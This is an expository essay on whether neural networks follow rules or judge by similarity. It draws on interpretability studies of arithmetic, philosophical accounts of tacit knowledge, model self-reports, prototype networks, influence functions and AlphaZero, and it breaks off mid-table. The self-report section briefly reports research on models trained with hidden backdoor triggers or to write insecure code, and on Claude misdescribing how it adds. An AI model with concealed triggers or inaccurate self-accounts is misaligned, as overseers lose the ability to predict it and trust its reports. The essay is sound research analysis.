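The helix captures most of what the model uses in addition, but less of what it uses in multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J adds in much the same way as the small clock network. On their account, its middle layers turn the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step where the model applies the trigonometric identities, so their evidence is stronger for how the model represents numbers than for how it adds them.

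### 36 + 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute network to imitate the model using sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly the active features influence one another and the answer. The graph contained two main paths.

One path estimates the sum. A feature for adding a number near 57 feeds into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a stored fact that such pairs have sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, which is the number ending in 5 nearest to 92.

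A child adding 36 and 59 in columns gets 15 from 6 + 9, writes down the 5 and carries the 1, which raises the tens from 8 to 9. The graph shows no carrying, although the model describes this schoolbook method when asked. The first digit of 95 comes from the rough estimate, which only has to be within five of the true sum. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85. A model that adds this way should therefore tend to make errors of exactly ten when its estimate is poor.

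The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't explicitly ask for a sum. In one example, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal that first appeared in 1960. The feature was active there, where the answer is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A graph drawn from the substitute network is only a hypothesis, because that network imitates the model imperfectly, but this intervention changed the model's own output.

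### Do the accounts conflict?

A helix can produce heuristics. Suppose that one unit reads the position of a sum s on the circle of 10, and is active when

cos(2π(s − 5)/10) > 0.9

It responds to 5, 15, 25 and so on, but not to their neighbours, for which the cosine is only 0.81. Suppose that another unit reads the circle of 100, and is active when

cos(2π(s − 92)/100) > 0.95

It responds to sums from 87 to 97. The only number below 100 that activates both units is 95. Someone cataloguing patterns would call the first a remainder heuristic and the second a range heuristic, while someone fitting waves would call them both readings of a helix. (The second unit also responds to sums from 187 to 197, so the model needs something else, such as the line in the helix, to rule out 195.)

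Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found real units that fit this description. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, ablating 28 units cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, whereas ablating all the others in that layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 units form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the units in a group jointly indicate where the sum lies on the corresponding circle. Two of the units respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and removing them made the model give more probability to the numbers next to the right answer.

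The model uses the same mechanism for months. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February, even though its activations arrange the months in a circle that it could have moved around instead. When Feucht and colleagues copied the intermediate result of such questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the number they expected, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. The model had often computed the right sum even when it named the wrong month.

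The accounts therefore describe much of the same machinery at different levels of detail, but they disagree about how organised it is. In a bag of heuristics, each heuristic contributes separately, whereas Feucht and colleagues found groups of units that work together. Anthropic's researchers, however, found features for numbers that start with particular digits, which waves describe badly. A model may also combine different methods. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites evidence that language models use separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, even when the model reads a number like 347 as a single piece of text. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that a combination of heuristics predicted models' comparisons better than the alternatives it tested, but adds that exact computation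 may exist alongside the heuristics.

### Rule, similarity or neither?

The last-digit path in Claude's sum looks like a rule by Hahn and Chater's test. A number either ends in 6 or it doesn't, and the stored fact includes nothing else about the number. The rough path is a partial match to an abstract representation, because a number can be more or less near 36. It belongs in the same cell of their table as a list of typical features. Neither path is similarity to exemplars, because neither compares 36 + 59 with a particular sum from the training text.

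The combination can still behave like a rule. Llama3.1-8B gets 98% of sums of two numbers below 100 right, which would be impossible if it only gave similar problems similar answers. By the feature-counting definition, a model that relies only on the size of the total and its last digit is near the rule end of the scale, however many units it uses to compute them.

Hu and colleagues' standard requires a finite set of basic steps that training data can cover. The two-path method can meet this standard for sums below 200 but not for addition in general. It needs only 100 facts about pairs of last digits, but unlike column addition, it also needs new range features as the numbers get larger. The months experiment may show such a limit. The intermediate result for August plus six sometimes came out as 114 instead of 14, perhaps because the model had never needed to represent hundreds when working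 with months.

So a large set of narrow conditions can amount to a rule over the range they jointly cover, even if many of them are partial matches. Outside that range they may give no answer, or a wrong one, where the rule for addition would still apply. Most of these studies used models that read a number of up to three digits as one piece of text. Nikankin and colleagues point out that a model that reads one digit at a time might use a different method, perhaps closer to column addition.

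### Networks that learn several rules

A network often has to work out which rule applies as well as how to apply it. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences in which each number depends on earlier ones, using arithmetic modulo 127 (values wrap around to 0 after 126). A two-layer transformer learned ten rules when a label identified the rule at each step, but only two when it had to infer the rule from the sequence. Without labels, larger transformers learned three rules and none learned four at once, although the two-layer transformer learned four when the researchers introduced them one at a time.

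Some networks learned a different rule from the one that generated the data. In one task, each number was the sum of the previous three, as in 1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 13. From the fifth number on, doubling the previous number and subtracting the one four places before the new one gives exactly the same results (13 is 2 × 7 − 1). This shortcut uses two earlier numbers instead of three, but it can't produce the fourth number, which would require a number from before the sequence began, so only the fourth number distinguishes the two rules. When a shortcut became available this early, the networks readily learned it and struggled with the original rule. When Chen and colleagues made the first prediction count 40 times as much in training, the network's accuracy at each position fitted the original rule, although it learned the later positions more slowly.

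Networks can also reuse a rule inside a larger task. *Assign and Add* (2026) found that a small transformer used one addition circuit, built on the same kind of waves, for plain sums and for sums within a longer problem.

### Categories with no correct answer

We can learn little from these findings about how a network represents "game" or "furniture". With addition, researchers can tell when the network has made a mistake, and they can compare its activations with a formula. If a network calls a rug furniture, they have no formula to determine whether it misapplied its criterion or they misdescribed that criterion. They also have no sensible guess about what structure to look for in its representation of furniture. For numbers, a circle of 10 is a sensible guess because the last digit repeats every ten steps in base ten, and even the months have a fixed order that researchers can look for.

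In arithmetic, relying on similar cases also leads to errors. The problems 36 + 59 and 36 + 60 are almost identical but have different answers. A fruit's closest neighbours are mostly other fruits, so a network that copied their label would usually be right, and learning a short condition would improve its accuracy much less. Barez and colleagues report that grokking also occurs outside such algorithmic tasks. But a late improvement on new photographs, say, would show only that the network had begun to generalise, which it could do by learning a better measure of similarity.

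## Can a system use criteria that it cannot state?

Johnny can pick out swans but may be unable to say what a swan is. He may sort birds by a criterion he can't put into words, such as neck length, or he may have no criterion at all. The same two possibilities arise for neural networks.

In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that a rule guides. For Quine, behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly, but a rule guides someone only if she knows the rule and can state it. The linguist Noam Chomsky had proposed a middle case, that speakers follow rules of grammar they can't state. Quine objected that two different sets of rules can allow exactly the same sentences. If a speaker can state neither set, her sentences give no reason to say that she follows one rather than the other.

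The philosopher Gareth Evans answered with a tiny invented language. It has ten names and ten descriptions, which combine into 100 sentences such as "John is bald". One speaker might learn the 100 sentences separately, while another learns the 20 parts and how to combine them. Both understand every sentence, but a brain injury could reveal the difference. The speaker who combines parts could lose the name "John" and all ten sentences that contain it, while the speaker who memorised sentences could lose any one of them and keep the rest. They would also learn differently, because a speaker who combines parts and meets a new name in one sentence can understand it with the other nine descriptions.

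The same kind of evidence could show whether Johnny judges by neck length. Suppose his father tells him that one of the long-necked birds was really a goose. If Johnny becomes less sure about every long-necked bird, whatever its colour and size, his earlier judgments probably all relied on neck length. If he doubts only the birds that look much like that one, he was probably judging by overall similarity.

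### Three grades of knowing a rule

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies turned this idea into a set of conditions for neural networks. His account has three grades. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) explains the account and applies it to language models.

The weakest is conformity, which Quine calls "fitting". Budding imagines a network that correctly labels pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers conform to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog, but they conform equally well to the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat and round pupils a dog. The network's answer to a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would eliminate one of these rules, but Budding points out that the other would still only describe what the network does, without explaining why.

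The strongest grade is explicit representation. For example, a program might store the statement "Paris is the capital of France" in a database and look it up whenever someone asks for the capital. Tacit knowledge lies between these two grades. The system contains no such statement, but something inside it causes its behaviour to follow the rule.

Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. Budding illustrates them with a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

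- **Semantic description:** the inputs and outputs must stand for something, as the names of cities do.
- **Causal systematicity:** cases that form a pattern in meaning must have a common cause inside the network. One component must help to produce "Paris" for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, for example. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers without meeting this condition.
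- **Syntactic structure:** the inputs in the pattern must share a physical property, such as one active unit, that brings the common component into play. (This has nothing to do with grammar.)

Intervening on the network can distinguish the two ways of completing the sentences, which gives Davies's account a reply to Quine. Changing the common component alters the answer to every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, while changing one memorised answer doesn't affect the others.

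However, Davies's conditions don't separate rules from similarity. They test whether a system treats a group of cases as one, which it can do with or without a stored rule. For example, the generalized context model can learn that AX and AW are stars and BW is a circle. If all its attention is on the first feature, it can't distinguish AX from AW, so it handles every A in the same way. It would then seem to have tacit knowledge that A means star, although it has stored only examples. If its attention is evenly divided, AX and AW each get their label mainly from their own stored copy, and no single component is responsible for both.

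Davies himself denied that typical neural networks have tacit knowledge, because he thought they fail the condition of syntactic structure. Such networks represent a word by a pattern of activity over many units, and the pattern varies with context. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" may produce a slightly different pattern from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no property in common, nothing ensures that the same component processes both. This argument has the awkward consequence of putting a network that handles new sentences well in the same class as a lookup table of stored answers.

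### Budding's case for language models

Budding argues that Davies's condition is too strict for language models and that a weaker one is enough. A language model's first layer, the embedding layer, turns each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She proposes that inputs with similar meanings need only have similar lists, since the network can then process them in the same way. In Hahn and Chater's terms, this replaces a strict match with a partial one. Similarity comes in degrees, so on her account a system could also have tacit knowledge of a rule to a degree.

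She may have conceded more than necessary. In GPT-J, one of the models her evidence comes from, the embedding layer gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence, and context changes the representation only in later layers. Two sentences that both contain "coffee" therefore share a property at the input, as Davies required. The weaker condition is needed for paraphrases that use different words.

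Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from an experiment published in 2022 by Kevin Meng, David Bau and others. They first disrupted a model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. The researchers then changed the weights in one of those layers so that the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The change mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. Budding reports that after a similar edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model wrote that someone walking there would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

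Budding calls this evidence preliminary for several reasons. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases, and others affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits to other layers worked about as well, so the layer the first step identifies may not be where the model stores the fact. A fact may also be spread over several layers.

The edit adds a new association, which can affect every paraphrase as long as they all produce similar activations where the researchers insert it. An effect across paraphrases therefore supports Budding's claim that the model recognises them as alike, but it is weaker evidence that a single component produced "Paris" before the edit.

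Arithmetic provides better evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. The feature works in written sums and elsewhere, and replacing it changed the model's output. It also looks more like part of a rule than the Eiffel Tower's location does, because it applies to many pairs of numbers. The Eiffel Tower association concerns a single object, so it couldn't help anyone decide whether a new case belongs to a category.

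### Using a criterion and representing the world

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that we have no good reason to think the parts of a trained network represent individual aspects of the world. He contrasts simple statistical equations, in which nearly every term stands for something scientists have measured, with some models of flowing liquids, in which time advances in jumps and everything happens on a flat grid. These liquid models can reproduce the overall flow, although many of their parts correspond to nothing in a real liquid. Duede thinks trained networks are highly idealised in a similar way. Their inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but that is no reason to believe everything in between does too.

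One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts a chemical property of materials. The researchers who built it saw that its first layer grouped the elements much as the periodic table does, and concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that this conclusion assumes what they needed to show. He makes a similar point about pictures that highlight the parts of a photograph a network relies on. If the beak and eyes of an eagle are highlighted, a person may conclude that the network knows what eagles look like, but networks often turn out to rely on something else, such as the blurred backgrounds of wildlife photographs.

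Most of this is compatible with Budding's argument, because a system can use a criterion that is a poor guide to the world. She describes an image network that recognised horses by a watermark on all the horse pictures in its training data. If one component produced the answer "horse" every time it detected the watermark, the network would have tacit knowledge of the rule "watermark means horse" while representing almost nothing about horses.

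The two views do conflict over how networks spread information among their parts. Duede considers the possibility that every weight helps represent everything the network has learned, so changing one weight changes what all the others contribute. No component could then be responsible for a particular pattern, so causal systematicity would be impossible. But the ablation experiments on arithmetic count against this extreme form of distribution, since a few units in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B mattered far more for addition than all the others in that layer. Duede's caution is still reasonable for the chemistry network, where nobody has a formula to compare with the activations.

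In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that language models, if they think at all, only associate one thing with another. They discuss an account of inference on which a system has a rule only if the rule is built into its architecture. On this account, a system might have a rule but often break it through error, or conform to a rule without having it.

They classify a transition from one thought to the next by how it can be changed. Someone who was sick after eating poisoned fish may still feel ill at the smell, even if he knows that the poison was to blame. Reasons don't remove the association, but repeated experience, reward or punishment can. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that further training changes language models in just these ways. A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will stop doing so after training on enough ordinary text. They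 also deny that chatting with a model changes it by giving it reasons.

This test may show that language models don't reason as people do, but it is a poor test of whether they use rules. Researchers can write down the procedure that the small network follows to add on a clock face, even though it also learned its method through training and further training is the obvious way to change it.

### Asking the model

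A user can ask a language model, unlike most neural networks, what rule it is following. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested whether the answers are right. Each input was a string of five words or digits, labelled "True" or "False" according to a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit".

The models saw 64 labelled strings and had to label a new one. To check whether a model was following the rule or a different one, the researchers also altered strings, for instance by replacing "bush" with "shrub" or misspelling "receive". They then asked the model to choose between two statements of the rule, or to state it in its own words. The table gives each model's average scores on the three rules it applied best to unaltered strings.

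| Model | Labels ordinary strings | Labels altered strings | Chooses the right statement | States the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| Curie (a smaller GPT-3) | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

GPT-3 labelled strings almost as well as GPT-4 but, much like Johnny, could rarely state the rule that its answers fitted.

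Sherburn and colleagues then trained GPT-3 to label strings by ten of the rules until it was over 90% accurate on both ordinary and altered strings. It still failed all 200 attempts to state the rule. Next they trained it on correct statements of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It never stated seven of the ten rules correctly, and its accuracy exceeded 15% on only one. Training helped more when the model had to choose between two statements. After training, it chose correctly more often than chance on nine rules.

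GPT-4's 72% is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because the labelled strings were still in the prompt when the model had to state the rule. A person who knew nothing about GPT-4's internals worked out even the hardest rule from only 16 strings, and GPT-4 could have worked out the rules the same way. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that a correct statement might just be the most likely continuation of the text. The visible examples also make GPT-3's failure harder to interpret, because a model that can't work out a rule from them may have trouble finding or wording rules in general.

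### Reports without examples

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about money and other decisions, in which the right answer was always the riskier option. The training data did not contain words like "risk". When they then asked the model to describe itself, with no examples in the prompt, it described itself as inclined to take risks. Another model, trained to write insecure code, described its code as insecure.

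These models could not have gotten the answer from the prompt, so their training must have affected what they reported. But the reports may not have come from the criteria behind their choices. Training may have made the first model more like a bold person in general, who both takes risks and describes himself as bold. "I take risks" also describes the model's choices without stating the criterion behind them. A model that always picked the largest prize, without considering the odds of winning it, could truthfully give the same report.

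The researchers also trained models to behave in a certain way only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. These models could sometimes tell that their behavior depended on a trigger, but by default they couldn't say what the trigger was, even though they used it as the criterion for when to behave that way.

A model can describe how it solved a problem without drawing on its own workings. When asked how it adds 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku describes carrying the 1, although its internals show no carrying. Its training data presumably included many explanations of carrying. If it had added by carrying, it could still have based the same description on those explanations, and the description would have been correct. A correct report is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge whenever general knowledge would lead to the same answer.

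### Training models to explain themselves

If the correct report is just a sensible guess, another model with similar general knowledge should be able to make it too. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to explain one target model, including a copy of the target, and compared how well they did.

In one task, an explainer model received a direction from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and had to describe what text activates it. The correct answers were existing labels for features of a sparse autoencoder. As the explainer, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on features it had not seen in training, and Qwen3-8B, a model from a different family, scored 70. A method that found the most similar feature in the training set and copied its label scored 59, so the trained models had learned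 to do more than copy the nearest label. The Llama copy reached 71% of its final score after training on only 0.8% of the available features.

Two other tasks concerned causes, with Qwen3-8B as the target. In one, the researchers replaced some of its activations on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" with activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the output would change, and to what. In the other, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer had to predict what would happen to the answer if they removed the hint. The table gives the share of predictions that were completely correct.

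| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, not trained to explain | 5% | 9% |

The question in the hint task, whether the hint decided the answer, comes closest to a request for the model's criterion. Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would change. Training therefore made a large difference, and general knowledge alone does not easily explain the gap between the two trained models.

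Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations. "Privileged" may be too strong, since in the task with features, two close relatives of the target explained it about as well as its own copy did. Llama-3.1-70B, which is much larger, scored only 64 when it had to learn from scratch how to translate the target's activations into its own format, but 74 when the researchers first trained the translation separately. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from having activations similar to the target's, which makes the target's activations easier to read.

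The hint task allows another explanation. A copy of Qwen3-8B would tend to answer the question as the target does, so it could predict what the target would answer without the hint by working out its own answer. It could do this without knowing why either model chooses that answer. The prediction would therefore not be a report of a criterion, even though it would draw on something that other models lack.

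Li and colleagues recommend checking the explainers' answers against direct experiments when the stakes are high. They also note that training the copy to explain the target changes the copy but not the target, so the two models are no longer quite identical.

A more demanding test would be to change a model's criterion and check whether its report changed too. If researchers altered a component so that the model sorted by shape instead of colour, but it still reported sorting by colour, its report could not have depended on the criterion it was using. Sherburn and colleagues suggest looking for parts of a model that contribute both to sorting and to stating the rule. Finding such parts would be evidence that the statement and the behaviour have a common source. A score for correct statements cannot establish this.

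## What does it show to explain a decision by training examples?

If Johnny can't say what makes a bird a swan, he can still point to a swan he has seen and say that the new bird looks like it. That is the natural explanation for anyone who sorts by similarity. There are two main ways to explain a neural network's decisions like this. One is to build a network that compares each input with stored prototypes before it answers, so the explanation describes a step in the calculation. The other is to take an ordinary network and estimate which training examples its answer depended on.

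### This looks like that

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known network of the first kind, ProtoPNet, and reported that it classified images about as accurately as a similar network without prototypes. As *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains, ProtoPNet first turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with a list of numbers for each cell. Every prototype is a list of the same length. ProtoPNet measures the squared distance d² between a prototype and each cell and turns it into a score:

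similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a very small number. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7 and a squared distance of 10 scores 0.1. The best of the 49 cells gives the prototype's score for the photograph. The last layer multiplies each prototype's score by a weight and adds up the results for each class.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) describes how these classifiers are trained. One term in the loss pulls some part of every photograph towards a prototype, and another pushes photographs away from the prototypes of other classes. Training also replaces each prototype with the nearest patch of a training photograph, so that a user can look at it. An explanation might then be that this bird's throat looks like the throat in a certain training photograph, and that the resemblance added a certain number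 of points to the total for its species.

Unlike the ordinary networks that Hahn and Chater had in mind, ProtoPNet matches its input to something stored. However, it compares lists of activations, and two patches with similar lists may not look alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found that specially designed noise, or the marks that JPEG compression leaves, could distort the comparison.

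Even when two patches look alike, a user can't tell whether the network matched their colour or their shape, as the review *This looks like what?* (2025) points out. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes changing one property of the image, such as its hue, and measuring how far the similarity score falls. If changing the hue lowers the score a lot and changing the shape barely affects it, the network matched mainly colour.

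### Prototypes for the next word

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, adapted the idea to language models. Their model, PRISM, changes only the last step of a transformer. Normally, a table of weights W turns the final activations z into a score for every possible next token. PRISM first compares z with a large set of prototypes, keeps the most similar few (16 in the basic version) and writes z as

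z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + r

Here p₁ is one of the chosen prototypes, a₁ is its similarity to z, and r is whatever the prototypes leave over. The token scores are then

Wz = a₁Wp₁ + a₂Wp₂ + … + Wr

so each prototype adds its own fixed pattern of scores, in proportion to its similarity.

In one children's story, Timmy learns that a broken thing can be fixed "with a little", and the model must predict the next word. One prototype mainly raised the score of "bit". Another raised the scores of "help" and "work", and a third raised those of "love", "care" and "kindness". For each prototype, the researchers can list the training passages whose activations lie closest to it.

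Those passages are informative only if the prototypes lie near real cases, so the training pulls each prototype towards its nearest activation and each activation towards its nearest prototype. This pull raised the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest activation from 0.18 to 0.99, and the model predicted text almost as well as without it. Ley and colleagues don't replace the prototypes with actual cases, so their prototypes are typical cases in the psychologists' sense, whereas ProtoPNet's are really exemplars.

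PRISM loses little accuracy compared with an ordinary model. With 1.6 billion weights, it averaged 48.95% on seven benchmarks, against 48.89% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. On another collection of text it was 2.4 percentage points behind, and three smaller versions were 1.3 to 2.1 points behind. Users can also change the model's behaviour by suppressing prototypes. Ley and colleagues suppressed 86 of the 16,384 prototypes because they favoured sexual words. The average score a judging model gave for sexual or similar content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the quality of the text stayed the same.

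But this explains only the final step of the computation. Because r is defined as the remainder, the terms always add up to Wz, which is what an ordinary last layer would compute from the same activations. The prototypes divide that sum into readable parts, and the training makes the activations easier to divide this way. The prototypes don't explain how up to 48 earlier layers turned Timmy's story into activations near "love" and "kindness". If those layers applied a rule, the list of similar passages would look much the same. Ley and colleagues propose putting prototypes in the earlier layers too.

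### What would change without this example?

With an ordinary network, the most direct way to find out whether an example mattered is to train the network again without it. Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang studied image classifiers along these lines in 2020. Chance affects every training run, so they trained thousands of networks on random portions of the data and compared those that had seen a given photograph with those that had not. They defined

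memorisation = chance of a correct label after training on the photograph − chance without it

If 90% of the networks that had seen a photograph labelled it correctly, but only 20% of the others did, the photograph's memorisation would be 0.7. If the networks had learned a rule that covered the photograph, they would label it correctly whether or not they had seen it, so its memorisation would be near zero.

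Many of the memorised photographs were unusual members of their class. Leaving them out of training reduced accuracy on new photographs by more than leaving out the same number at random, so memorising them was useful. In some cases, whether the network classified a new photograph correctly depended on a single training photograph, usually one that looked very much like it. For such a pair, naming the training example is a good explanation. This works less well for common cases. If a network was trained on a thousand photographs of ordinary swans, removing any one of them will change almost nothing, so no single photograph explains why the network recognises a new swan.

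Even for small models, Kowal and colleagues note, this kind of retraining has become too expensive. Influence functions estimate its result from a single trained network. For a training example z and a new case q, the influence is

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on z would rise as each weight increases. The Hessian H describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H gives the direction in which the weights would shift if z counted slightly less in training, and multiplying that shift by ∇L(q) gives the change in the loss on q. A positive influence means that z helped, because the loss on q would rise without it.

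The formula extrapolates from a tiny change in an example's weight in the loss to the example's complete removal, which can make its prediction inaccurate. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and outputs w for every input. Its training labels are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss is half the squared error. Training sets w to the average, 3. The gradient for the third example is 3 − 6 = −3, and H is 1. Dividing the gradient by H and by the number of examples gives a predicted shift of −1 if that example is removed, so w should fall to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5, so the formula underestimates the shift by a third. With 1,000 examples, it would underestimate the shift by only a thousandth.

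The formula is harder to apply to large networks. H has a row and a column for every weight, so it is too large to compute for a language model, let alone invert. The crudest approximation ignores H and takes the dot product of the two gradients, which is the quantity that Domingos's path kernel adds up over training. K-FAC builds an approximate H from smaller tables for each layer. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens. Retraining gives a somewhat different network each time, so the effect of removing one example depends partly on chance.

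### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to investigate whether language models solve problems by retrieving answers. It studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations. The researchers ranked 5 million documents from the training data by their influence on each answer.

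The 500 documents that most influenced a factual question included its answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one. For mathematical questions they almost never did, even when the answer was elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Instead, the influential documents often showed how to do that kind of problem, in formulas or code. A document that strongly influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whatever numbers they contained. Different factual questions depended on mostly separate sets of documents, and individual documents usually had more influence on them than on mathematical questions.

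This is good evidence that the models do not copy the answer from the nearest problem they have seen. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn a procedure they can apply more widely. It is harder to say whether they learn it as a rule. A worked slope problem in a training document is an exemplar in Kuhn's sense, and Kuhn's students also learned from problems with different numbers. The influence scores show that the models treat slope questions alike, but not how they answer them.

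Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied the same method to the later training that teaches models to reason at length. Hard mathematics problems had the most influence on mathematical reasoning and also helped with programming, though easy programming tasks helped more with programming. When the researchers included more of both in the training data, a model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 20%, and its score on a programming test rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the first gain is three more correct answers.

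### How far can the scores be trusted?

To check whether influential examples have the property that matters, researchers need to know which examples the model learned it from. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models twice, once on a full collection of text and once without the sentences that had a particular property. For instance, they removed sentences with words like "himself" and tested whether the model still preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". If only the model trained on the full collection did, it had learned the difference from the removed sentences, so a good influence method should rank them highly.

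They also compared a training sentence's influence on the right version with its influence on the wrong one. Of the sentences the best method ranked in its top ten, up to 86% contained the property for constructions like "There are few cars". The figure was at most 51% for certain questions and for words like "anymore" that need a negative, and only 30% for "himself" and "herself". A simple search for matching words scored 100% on that last test. Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant, such as "The boy hurt his knee", which contains no reflexive pronoun but matches "boy" with "his".

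The scores were less useful for facts, such as which country Paris is the capital of. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 19% of the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for each fact mentioned both names in the fact, while 66% mentioned only one. Fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." also scored highly. Some of these sentences may still have influenced the model's answers, since a model trained on many mentions of a city may guess that city more often. But the lists mostly didn't show where the model had learned the fact. These models were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so results may differ for larger models.

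Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. One popular attribution method, TRAK, recovered about 90% of those documents when each fact appeared in a single document, but less than 10% when it appeared in 50. A refined version of K-FAC fell from 70% to 45% over the same range. Adding irrelevant documents that were worded like the question reduced TRAK's score almost to zero.

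Part of the trouble comes from the loss, whose gradient usually contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the right token. If the model has learned to predict a token with probability 0.99, that token's gradient is multiplied by 0.01, even if the token states the fact in question. Averaging over the whole document dilutes the token's contribution further. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test, this raised the share of correct documents found from 1% to 100%.

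However, better scores for repeated facts would measure something different from what Feldman and Zhang measured. If 50 documents state a fact, removing one will hardly affect the model, even though all 50 support its answer. The method can identify documents that support an answer or documents whose removal would change it, and users need to know which kind it identifies.

A method that needs much less computation would skip gradients and measure only how close a new case is to the training data. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, tested how well this closeness predicts performance. When they added paraphrases of test questions to a model's later training data, closeness predicted the resulting gains in accuracy. The relationship was much weaker for a model's original training text. The model tended to predict a text slightly better when the text's nearest neighbours in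 the training data were closer, but worse when the text was closer to a random sample of that data.

### Teaching grandmasters by example

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people some of what it had learned without putting it into words.

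They represented each concept as a direction v in AlphaZero's activations. For a given position, they took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one that it had considered. They then looked for a direction with as few non-zero entries as possible that satisfied

v · (activations after each preferred move) ≥ v · (activations after each worse move)

Other positions that met the same condition served as examples of the concept. To check that a concept could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of the concept's examples and tested it on others. The earlier version improved more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers also discarded concepts that they could reconstruct better from the activations for human games than from those for AlphaZero's games.

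Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts or told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together, so they had less help than Johnny, whose father told him the names of the birds.

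| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
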